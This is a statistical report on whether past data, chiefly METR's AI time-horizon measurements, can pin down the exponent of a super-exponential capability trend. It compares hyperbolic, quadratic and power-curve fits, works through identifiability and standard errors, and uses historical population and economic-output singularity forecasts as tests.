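# Can the growth exponent of a super-exponential AI capability trend be estimated from past data?

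## What a growth exponent is and what it means to identify it

The growth exponent of a trend in AI capability is a number that sets how quickly the trend speeds up. Many measures of AI progress grow roughly exponentially, so each doubling takes about as long as the last. Some forecasters expect the doublings to get shorter, for instance because AI systems take over part of the work of building their successors. To make such a forecast, they need to estimate how much shorter each one will be. The AI Futures Model simulates when AI will automate software and research work. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that changing the equivalent setting in this model can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to do all of a leading developer's coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Most attempts to estimate the exponent use METR's data. The question is whether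 past measurements can show how fast the doublings are shortening, if they are.

### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

Write $H$ for measured capability. Growth is exponential when $H$ rises at a rate proportional to its own size:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH$$

Here $a$ is the growth rate, and the doubling time, $\ln 2 / a$, never changes. A graph of $\log H$ against time is a straight line. One extra parameter turns this into a family of curves:

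$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH^{1+p}$$

The growth rate is now $aH^p$, where $p$ is the growth exponent, so it depends on current capability, $H$. At $p = 0$, growth is exponential again. A negative $p$ makes the growth rate fall as $H$ rises, and a positive $p$ makes it increase. At $p = 0.15$, for example, a tenfold rise in $H$ raises the growth rate by about 40%.

The equation did not start with AI. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* applies it to population and financial indices, and Smith and Moore set its solution as an exercise for students on the website of the Mathematical Association of America. The method is to put everything involving $H$ on one side,

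$$H^{-(1+p)}\,dH = a\,dt,$$

and integrate from the starting level $H_0$ at time zero. For positive $p$ this gives

$$H(t) = \left[\,ap\,(T - t)\,\right]^{-1/p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{a\,p\,H_0^{\,p}}.$$

As $t$ approaches $T$, the bracket shrinks to zero, and since the power is negative, $H$ goes to infinity. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and the date $T$ is called the finite-time singularity. An exponential curve grows very large but is finite on every date.

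The same solution gives the time that $H$ needs to double from any level:

$$\frac{1 - 2^{-p}}{a\,p\,H^{p}}$$

The next doubling starts from $2H$, which multiplies the denominator by $2^p$ and leaves the numerator unchanged. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{-p}$ times as long as the one before, regardless of $a$ or the starting level. Forecasters often express this as a shrink rate $\alpha$, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Then $1 - \alpha = 2^{-p}$, so $p = -\log_2(1 - \alpha)$. A shrink rate of 10% means $p = -\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15.

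The singularity arises because the doubling times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the total is six months times $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$, a series that sums to ten, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. If each doubling takes 5% less time ($p \approx 0.07$), the singularity is ten years off, and at 20% less ($p \approx 0.32$) it is two and a half years off. *Financial bubbles (2014)* gives an example with faster acceleration, in which a population's growth rate doubles every time the population does ($p = 1$). The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.3 and the third 8.7, and the process cannot run past 69.3 years.

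An infinite value makes no sense for most quantities, so the formula must stop describing the world by the date of the singularity. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* gives one way this can happen. If a process moves in steps that each take a fixed length of time, its doubling time can shrink only until it is about as long as a step. Growth then follows a different curve, which is still very steep but has no singularity.

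### Three curves under one name

Growth is super-exponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth meets this definition, but so do other curves. One is a quadratic in log capability, $\log H = b + ct + dt^2$ with $d$ positive, where the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Another is a power curve, $\log H = b + ct^k$ with $k$ above 1, where log capability rises as a power of time. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, uses the quadratic and the power curve as its two main super-exponential candidates.

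Neither of them has a singularity, because $\log H$ is finite at every date and so $H$ is too. The power curve, $\log H = t^k$, can be rewritten so that its growth rate depends on $H$, as in the growth equation. Its growth rate is then $k(\log H)^{(k-1)/k}$, which rises with the logarithm of capability. This is a much weaker feedback than the hyperbola's, where the growth rate rises with a power of capability itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* makes the more general point that growth at a rate of $A^{1+\epsilon}$ reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive $\epsilon$, while growth at a rate of $A\log A$ outruns every exponential but remains finite at every date. The common belief that faster-than-exponential growth must end in a singularity comes from writing the equation with a power of $A$.

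The table counts the doublings that each curve completes if its first doubling takes one year.

| Curve | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Power of time, $k = 1.5$ | 11 | 27 | 32 |
| Quadratic ($\log_2 H = t^2$) | 25 | 81 | 100 |
| Hyperbola, 10% shrink rate | 7 | 22 | infinitely many |

The hyperbola is below both the quadratic and the power curve at year nine, and it overtakes the quadratic only in the last few hours of year ten. This is partly due to the settings used here, which start the quadratic and the power curve at a growth rate of zero, so both accelerate sharply at first. Still, a singularity describes where a curve ends, and a curve without one may sooner reach the tenth or twentieth doubling that a forecaster cares about.

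The shrink rate is the same at every doubling on the hyperbola, but it falls with each doubling on the quadratic in the table. The quadratic's second doubling takes 59% less time than its first, while its hundredth takes only about half a percent less than its ninety-ninth. A shrink rate estimated from any stretch of the quadratic would therefore be wrong for the next stretch. So referring to "the" growth exponent of a trend assumes that the trend is hyperbolic (or exponential, with $p = 0$).

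### METR's time horizon

Estimating the growth exponent requires a numerical measure for $H$. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and computed it in two steps.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. For most of them METR timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts; for the rest it used researchers' estimates. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long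 ones:

$$\text{probability of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

The human time for the task is $t$, and $s$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is $h$, because the formula gives one half at $t = h$. For OpenAI's model o1, the fit gave an $h$ of about 39 minutes, so the curve predicts that o1 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 39 minutes and less often on longer ones. The curve also gives a horizon for 80% success, $h \times (1/4)^{1/s}$, which was four to six times shorter than $h$ in the 2025 paper. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

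In the second step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. For models from 2019 to 2025, the line rose by one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, though METR (2026) finds shorter doubling times among recent models. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, so the headline doubling time assumes $p = 0$. Estimating $p$ requires fitting a hyperbola instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to fit the individual horizons, so the horizons do not depend on any assumption about $p$.

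The time-horizon scale itself can affect the estimated exponent. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models passing through the flat region would double their horizons quickly without a matching gain in ability, and a trend fitted through that stretch would have curvature that comes from the tasks. Even with perfect tasks, the exponent depends on how progress is measured. For example, squaring every horizon halves $p$ for the same history.

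The horizon estimates are also rough. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, and finds that other reasonable choices of success curve can lower the figures for recent models by up to 35%. It treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR's measurements are therefore least reliable for the newest and longest horizons, where an acceleration should be easiest to see.

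An infinite time horizon is meaningful, which favours a curve with a singularity. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite horizon because no task would be too long for it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will turn out to have been faster than exponential, with an asymptote at the date of its deployment. But this argument doesn't determine $p$, since many curves can reach infinity on the same date, and the horizon could also jump to infinity from an ordinary exponential trend.

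### Two ways to fail to find a parameter

Data identify a parameter when only one value of it is compatible with them. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models (2026)* distinguishes structural identifiability, which means that perfect, noise-free observations would determine the parameter, from practical identifiability, which means that a finite set of noisy observations does.

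A customer buys one coffee and one slice of cake every morning and keeps receipts that show only the total. However many receipts the customer collects, they give the sum of the two prices but not either price. Adding one receipt for coffee alone would determine both. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens (2018)* describes identifiability as "a property of the model together with the specified measurement or data."

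Suppose someone on a diet loses a steady 300 grams a week and weighs themselves every morning. With perfect scales and no changes in body water, two days of readings would be enough to find the rate. In practice, readings vary by perhaps 700 grams from day to day, so after one week the estimated weekly loss has a standard error of about 900 grams, three times the loss itself. After six months, the standard error is under 10 grams if the daily errors are independent. The difficulty here is practical, and a longer record solves it. According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems (2018)*, more informative data may overcome a practical failure, but a structural one requires a change in what is measured or in the model.

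The growth exponent $p$ passes the structural test provided that $a$ stays constant. For example, if we knew that one doubling took exactly 200 days and the next took exactly 180, then $2^{-p} = 0.9$, which gives $p \approx 0.15$. But if $a$ can drift, as it might when spending on AI research rises year after year, then for any value of $p$ some path of $a$ reproduces the history of $H$ exactly. A trend with $p = 0$ and steadily growing investment can therefore look identical to a true hyperbola. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the inputs to research as well as the resulting capability.

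Even with $a$ constant, a little noise can change the estimate of $p$ a lot. An error of up to 20 days either way in the length of the second of those doublings would put the estimate anywhere from zero to 0.32.

Researchers disagree about how good an estimate must be to count as practical identification. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models (2024)* reports one definition that requires only a finite confidence interval. That is too lenient for forecasting. An interval for $p$ from −0.1 to 0.4 is finite, yet it includes a slowdown, steady exponential growth and a singularity about four doubling times away. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models (2025)* notes that there is no accepted definition and proposes one based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply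 the quality of the fit peaks around the best estimate. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues had already argued in *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) that this matrix has severe shortcomings for the purpose. They prefer the profile likelihood, which is also easier to picture. To compute it, a forecaster fixes $p$ at zero, refits all the other parameters and records how good the fit is, then repeats this with $p$ at 0.05, 0.1 and so on. If the fit is about as good at 0.3 as at zero, the data have not identified $p$ well enough to be useful for forecasting.

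Bayesian statistics has its own version of this check. The prior is the set of probabilities an analyst assigns to a parameter's possible values before looking at the data, and the posterior is the set after taking the data into account. If the two are nearly the same, the data contained little information about the parameter. This happened in the reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity to METR's results. The posterior for the date of the singularity "didn't really move from the prior at all." On the hyperbola defined above, the time left until the singularity equals 1 divided by the product of $p$ and the current growth rate, so an analyst who knows the growth rate well but has learned nothing about the date has also learned nothing about $p$.

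## Why the exponent shows only in the curvature of the record

To see which feature of a record carries information about $p$, take the natural logarithm of capability, $y = \ln H$, and follow its slope. On a hyperbola the slope of $y$ at any moment is the growth rate, $aH^p$. Call it $b$. Differentiating once more gives the bend:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = aH^{p} = b, \qquad \frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = p\,aH^{p}\,\frac{dy}{dt} = p\,b^2$$

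Now suppose a forecaster fits a quadratic to the record, $y = y_0 + bt + ct^2$, counting time from the middle of the record. The second derivative of the quadratic is $2c$. Setting it equal to $p\,b^2$ gives

$$p = \frac{2c}{b^2}$$

The level $y_0$ has dropped out, so knowing how capable today's models are doesn't help us estimate $p$. The slope $b$ remains, but only to scale the curvature $c$. A trend that doubles every seven months is compatible with any value of $p$ until we measure the curvature. If $c$ is zero, $p$ is also zero, however steep the trend is.

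A quadratic isn't a hyperbola, so the formula is an approximation, but a good one for records of the length that matters here. Fitting a quadratic to an exact hyperbola with $p = 0.15$, over six years with a seven-month doubling time in the middle, returns a $p$ of about 0.15. (This calculation and those that follow are original, apart from results credited to a named source.)

Epidemiologists use the same test to detect growth that is slower than exponential. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* models the early phase of an outbreak with $C' = rC^p$, where $C$ is the cumulative number of cases. The exponent in this equation corresponds to $1 + p$ in this report's notation. A downward bend on a logarithmic plot shows that growth is slower than exponential.

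### How precisely a record fixes the bend

Suppose the record contains $n$ models, evenly spaced over $L$ years, and each model's log horizon misses the true curve by an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the slope of a straight line through such points, *The Omega Counter, a Frequency Counter Based on the Linear Regression* (2015) derives a variance of $12\sigma^2/(nL^2)$. The curvature works the same way. Least squares divides $\sigma^2$ by the summed squared deviations of the explanatory variable, here $t^2$, from its own average. Between $-L/2$ and $L/2$, $t^4$ averages $L^4/80$ and $t^2$ averages $L^2/12$, so the sum is $n(L^4/80 - L^4/144) = nL^4/180$. Hence

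$$\text{standard error of } c = \sqrt{\frac{180\,\sigma^2}{nL^4}}$$

Doubling the span of the record cuts this error by 75%, while doubling the number of models cuts it by only 29%. Getting the same 75% cut from more models would take sixteen times as many.

This is because a gentle curve is hard to tell from a straight line over a short period. If a straight line joins the two ends of the earlier hyperbola with $p = 0.15$ on the logarithmic plot, the horizon in the middle of the six-year record is about a third of what the line implies. If the line instead joins the ends of the central two years, the horizon in the middle is only 11% below it. Data from more models would help average out the noise around that gap but would not widen it.

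Dividing by $b^2$ turns the error in $c$ into an error in $p$. If $D$ is the number of doublings in the record, the result is

$$\text{standard error of } p \approx \frac{56\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,D^2}$$

so what counts in the end is how many doublings the record covers, and a fast trend partly makes up for a short one. This version leaves out the uncertainty in $b$, which is zero in its effect at $p = 0$ and small at the values considered here.

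Suppose the record has 15 models over six years with a doubling every seven months, which resembles the record Kwa and colleagues had in 2025. Suppose also that $\sigma$ is 0.5, so that a typical model is off the curve by a factor of about 1.6. This value is reasonable because METR (2026) puts the historical error bars on a single horizon at about a factor of two each way, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.35, and real unevenness in progress adds to that. Kwa and colleagues' straight-line fit explains at least 96% of the variance in log horizons, which leaves a scatter of at most 0.4 to 0.5.

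The standard error of $p$ is then 0.068. (The formula assumes many points; the exact sum for 15, with one at each end of the record, gives 0.060.) If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, $p$ would be 0.15, a little over two standard errors from zero. A record like this would be just enough to distinguish the 10% rule from plain exponential growth, but not from a 5% rule, where $p$ is 0.07. Distinguishing the two rules would take a standard error of about 0.04, which would require 44 models in the same six years, or the same 15 spread over nearly eight years.

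Forecasters who think the trend changed in 2024 might prefer to use only recent models. With 15 models over two years and a doubling every four months, the standard error of $p$ is 0.20, which is larger than the exponent they want to estimate. Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem estimating the ordinary slope. Their first dataset had nine models from 2023 and 2024, covering five doublings, and gave a doubling time of about six months, but using only the 2024 data gave about three months. Under the assumptions above, the standard error of $p$ in the nine-model dataset would be 0.37.

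To lengthen the record, METR wrote 66 very short tasks so that it could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models too weak to score on the existing ones. METR argues that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same either way. In the 15-model example, moving the first point by that factor of six changes the slope by about 9%, which supports METR's argument. But it also moves $p$ by about 0.10, two-thirds of the exponent that the 10% rule implies. The curvature is measurable only because the record covers a long span, and the estimate of $p$ depends heavily on the oldest and weakest models.

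### Why 15 models count as fewer

The calculation so far treats each model as an independent measurement of the trend. But METR gives every model largely the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every estimate at once. Kwa and colleagues write that errors in the horizons are highly correlated for this reason. An error that shifts all the log horizons equally changes $y_0$ but not $b$ or $c$, which is why they trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

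The harmful errors are those shared only by neighbouring models. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks that take a person a second or two, and a 2026 model's depends on tasks that take many hours. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, or if METR has overestimated how long they take people, all the recent horizons rise together and the curve bends upwards. The suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results. Excluding the tasks it has made public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which this model did unusually well. A change of that size to the last point in the 15-model example would move $p$ by 0.03.

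An error in a measurement method used for every model can also bend the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. If the last three horizons in the example carried the full error, the estimate of $p$ would be about 0.02 too high. This bias is small compared with the standard error of 0.068, but measuring more models with the same faulty method would not have reduced the bias.

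The models aren't independent either. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in the tasks they complete. They suggest that training models to act as agents, through reinforcement learning on task outcomes, may explain the faster growth since 2024. If several developers adopt such a method at about the same time, their models rise above the old trend together, and this one-time jump can look like curvature.

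Selecting which models to include also links the errors. The trend line in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses only models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one. A model is more likely to qualify if its measured horizon is too high. Later models must then exceed that inflated value to be included, so the error in one point affects which points come next.

Nobody has firmly estimated the combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the 15 models fall into clusters of three with identical errors, so they count as only five independent models. The standard error of $p$ then rises from 0.068 to 0.12, and an exponent of 0.15 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

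Longer-lasting errors would make the exponent even harder to estimate. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, calculates the smallest difference between two exponents that any method could detect, for laws such as the one relating a city's income to its population. When cities grow steadily and their deviations from the law fade quickly, the information in the data grows with the cube of the record's length. In 51 years of income data from 381 US metropolitan areas, however, the deviations drifted like a random walk and persisted for decades. Treating them as independent noise overstated the precision of the standard estimate sixfold. Distinguishing theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 would take, at best, about two decades of data from all 381 areas combined, or centuries to millennia of data from a single city.

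Kirkley's exponent isn't the growth exponent, so those figures don't apply to AI. The warning about drift still applies, because there is only one AI frontier to observe. If its deviations from the curve drift in the same way, extra models released in the same years add almost no information about $c$, since each has the same deviation as its neighbours.

Sea-level researchers have had the same problem with a quadratic fit much like the one above. In *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014) estimated the quadratic term for every start date and record length in ten tide gauges and two averaged series. In single gauges, the acceleration was rarely distinguishable from zero in records shorter than about 130 years, because slow natural swings in sea level dominated its size and sign. The full New York and Brest records showed a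 significant acceleration, but neither did when started in 1880 or 1900. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the best way to detect an acceleration sooner is to understand the slow swings and subtract them. For AI, that would mean knowing how much of the recent rise came from particular changes in training, which is harder to establish than the time horizons.

### From the exponent to the date

On a hyperbola, the singularity lies $1/(pb)$ years after the middle of the record. With a doubling every seven months, $b$ is 1.19 per year. A six-year record ends three years after its middle.

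| $p$ | Shrink rate | Singularity, years from the middle of the record | Years after the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 14% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 10% | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.08 | 5% | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 17 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 42 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 84 | 81 |
| 0 | 0 | never | never |

The first three rows are roughly one standard error apart. Lowering $p$ from 0.22 to 0.15 delays the singularity by less than two years, and lowering it from 0.15 to 0.08 delays it by five. Because the date depends on $1/p$, the delays keep growing as $p$ nears zero: going from 0.05 to 0.02 adds 25 years, and going from 0.02 to 0.01 adds another 42. If errors are independent, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.15 extends down to 0.016, which puts the singularity 51 years after the middle of the record. At the upper end, $p$ cannot exceed 0.28, because the singularity would then fall before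 the release of the last model, whose horizon was finite. If the 15 models count as only five independent ones, the interval for $p$ includes zero and the singularity has no latest date.

Uncertainty in $p$ affects forecasts of nearer milestones much less. Kwa and colleagues note that going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month takes about eight doublings. At a constant 218 days each, these would take 4.8 years. If the first takes 218 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they would take 3.4 years. Across the 95% interval for $p$ just described, the total runs from 2.7 to 4.6 years. That range is about two years wide, compared with half a century for the singularity date, because the shrinking has only eight doublings to build up.

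### What a profile likelihood shows

A common shortcut for putting error bars on the singularity date is to convert the standard error of $p$ into years. At $p = 0.15$ with independent errors, this gives a standard error of 2.5 years and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 10.6 years after the middle of the record. The interval is wrong at both ends, because it starts more than two years before the last model's release and leaves out four decades of later dates that are consistent with the data.

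The profile likelihood, which refits all the other parameters at each fixed value of the one in question, avoids this. Wieland and colleagues point out that its intervals can be asymmetric and don't depend on how the analyst writes the model. A profile over $p$ and a profile over the date therefore give matching results. Wieland and colleagues also show a case in which the standard-error method gives a finite interval for a parameter that the data don't determine in practice.

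*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) distinguishes three shapes of likelihood profile. If the profile is flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If it has a peak but levels off on one or both sides, the non-identifiability is practical. If it falls away quickly on both sides, the data identify the parameter. The singularity date's profile has a peak but levels off on the late side, because the hyperbola approaches an exponential as the date moves into the far future. By the usual rule, a 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, so the interval has a late end only if the exponential's log-likelihood is more than 1.92 below the peak.

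In the worked example with $p$ estimated at 0.15, the exponential lies 2.4 below the peak if the 15 models are independent. The profile over dates crosses the threshold before it levels off, so the interval closes, but only after 51 years. If the models count as only five independent ones, the exponential lies 0.8 below the peak. The profile then never reaches the threshold on the late side, which, according to *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017), makes the confidence interval infinite.

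This approach has a precedent in finance. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, fitted a model of market bubbles whose price curve has a finite-time singularity, and used a modified profile likelihood to predict an interval of dates instead of a single date. They tested it on synthetic prices and three historical bubbles, using windows of roughly 100 to 750 days. Daily prices gave them hundreds of observations per bubble, whereas METR's frontier record for 2019 to 2025 had 12 models. Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit curves with more parameters than an exponential to that record because they thought such curves would probably overfit.

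## World population and output: hyperbolic fits tested by time

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. There are now decades of later data to test the fit against. As of early October 2026, the calculated date is five weeks away and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

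### The 1960 fit

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be an exception, because a species that communicates can cooperate against nature, and a larger population can cooperate more effectively. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population $N$, which leads to a hyperbola. Their least-squares fit was

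$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. The data were 24 published estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958, and the typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues gave the power as 0.990 ± 0.009 and the date as 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The growth exponent $p$ is the reciprocal of the power, or about 1.01, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

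They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years from hers, and Napoleon to within 30 from his. These errors are measured against the date from the 1960 fit, which hadn't arrived, so the claim shows only that fits to the earlier parts of a record roughly agree with a fit to all of it. As a share of the time remaining until that date, the error shrank only from about a quarter for Charlemagne to a seventh for Napoleon.

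Von Foerster and colleagues thought their own position was much safer because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That figure is correct in years, but the curve doubles fewer than five times between AD 0 and 1958 and infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

### How population left the curve

The table compares the 1960 curve with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

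| Year | 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve implied growth of only 1.7% in 1968, so population was pulling ahead of it just as the acceleration ended. A check against the 1980 population would have suggested that the forecast was slightly too low. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and its 2026 doomsday. By then the curve required growth of 3% a year, and the actual rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. Growth rates therefore revealed the forecast's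 failure long before population totals did.

The UN now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026). The 1960 curve passed 10.3 billion around the start of 2009.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children even as they became richer. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Data up to 1958 clearly showed that growth had accelerated for centuries. They couldn't show that the link between prosperity and population growth would soon end, because it still held worldwide. The margin of ±5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine the date if growth stays hyperbolic. It doesn't include the chance that growth stops being hyperbolic, which happened within ten years.

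### From population to economic output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave hyperbolic population growth a firmer economic basis. In his model, more people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per person stays near subsistence, so population follows the hyperbolic growth equation. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, relating the growth rate in each interval to the population at its start. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer's estimate of $p$ was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, on data ending in 1960. Another Kremer regression gave 1.03.

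Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, objected that Kremer's method treats the random error in each interval as something added at the end. In reality a plague or an invention changes the size of the economy, and so changes all later growth. His own model builds the shocks into the growth process. For gross world product $Y$, the value of everything the world produces in a year, it is

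$$dY = \left(sY^{1+p} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+p}}\;dW$$

The first term produces the hyperbolic growth, and $s$ sets how much output people reinvest. The second term is decay at a constant rate when $\delta$ is negative. In the last term, $dW$ is a random shock at each instant and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman scaled the shocks this way so that the equation could be solved exactly. On data simulated from this model, his fitting method recovered $p$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

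Fitted to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a $p$ of 0.552 with a standard error of 0.049, so each doubling takes about 32% less time than the last. The median date of the singularity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the probability of avoiding the singularity is about 1 in $10^{69}$, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make it merely possible. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which ideas arrive at random and speed up the arrival of later ones. For any positive exponent in that model, randomness affects only when the explosion happens.

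The estimate of $p$ depends more on the analyst's choices than its standard error of 0.049 suggests. Roodman's preferred fit uses one observation per decade after 1950. Using every year instead lowers $p$ to 0.429, a change of two and a half standard errors, because it gives more weight to a period of steady growth. Extending the record back to a million years ago gives a $p$ of 0.629 and a median date of 2041 with the ten-year data, and a $p$ of 0.518 and a median date of 2060 with the annual data.

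Fitting the same model to population instead of output gives a similar exponent $p$, about half of Kremer's 1.03, but moves the median singularity date from 2047 to 2175. Two series with nearly the same estimated $p$ can therefore give singularity dates more than a century apart.

Recent growth fits the model badly. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, then checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly across their predicted ranges, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were low. Long runs of errors in the same direction are like the drifting deviations that make a standard error too small.

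If output had followed a smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and a singularity in 2047, it would have grown about 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019. It actually doubled. Keeping the exponent but using the actual growth rate for those years moves the singularity to about 2059. Roodman acknowledges the slowdown and says it is hard to know whether it is permanent or a century-long pause. He doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse.

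Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a theory in which output feeds back into growth, combined with the fall in birth rates, explains both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since. On this account, the exponent describes a feedback loop that depended on population growth, so an estimate from the years when the loop was intact doesn't apply after it has weakened.

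### One curve or a few jumps

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had instead modelled world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing component can be too small to notice for most of that time. Once it becomes a large part of the total, the growth rate of the whole economy rises towards that component's rate and then stays there. The model can reproduce the agricultural and industrial revolutions in this way.

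A sum of two exponentials can produce a large growth exponent, even though $p$ is zero for each part. Suppose one sector grows ten times as fast as the rest of the economy. When that sector makes up a tenth of total output, the curvature of the total corresponds to a $p$ of about 2. This falls to 0.67 when the sector makes up half of output, and to 0.09 when it makes up nine-tenths. An analyst who fitted a hyperbola during the changeover would predict a singularity, although growth was about to settle at a new constant rate.

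Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the historical data can't rule out this kind of explanation. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well. As far as Garfinkel could trace them, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets, including estimates based on radiocarbon dating, and found that the best-grounded ones weakly conflict with hyperbolic growth.

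Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data in a reply to Garfinkel. Growth appears faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could explain the difference, and Christiano thought the real error could well be larger. He still favoured continuous acceleration. A series of three exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable parameters, but he thought it fitted terribly after 1500, the only period for which both sides consider the data reliable. He also noted that the jumps seemed to fall at different dates in different archaeological series, which is what random variation around a smooth acceleration would produce.

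In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $p$ equals 1, although any $p$ above zero leads to a singularity. He also asked for an explicit model of the errors, because without one nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another. But he agreed that growth might come in episodes, as his own model's failure to predict the nineteenth century suggests. He added that Hanson's account doesn't remove the prospect of explosive growth. Hanson extrapolated from past transitions to a next one with a doubling time of days or weeks, and a continuing series of ever-faster transitions would also approach a singularity.

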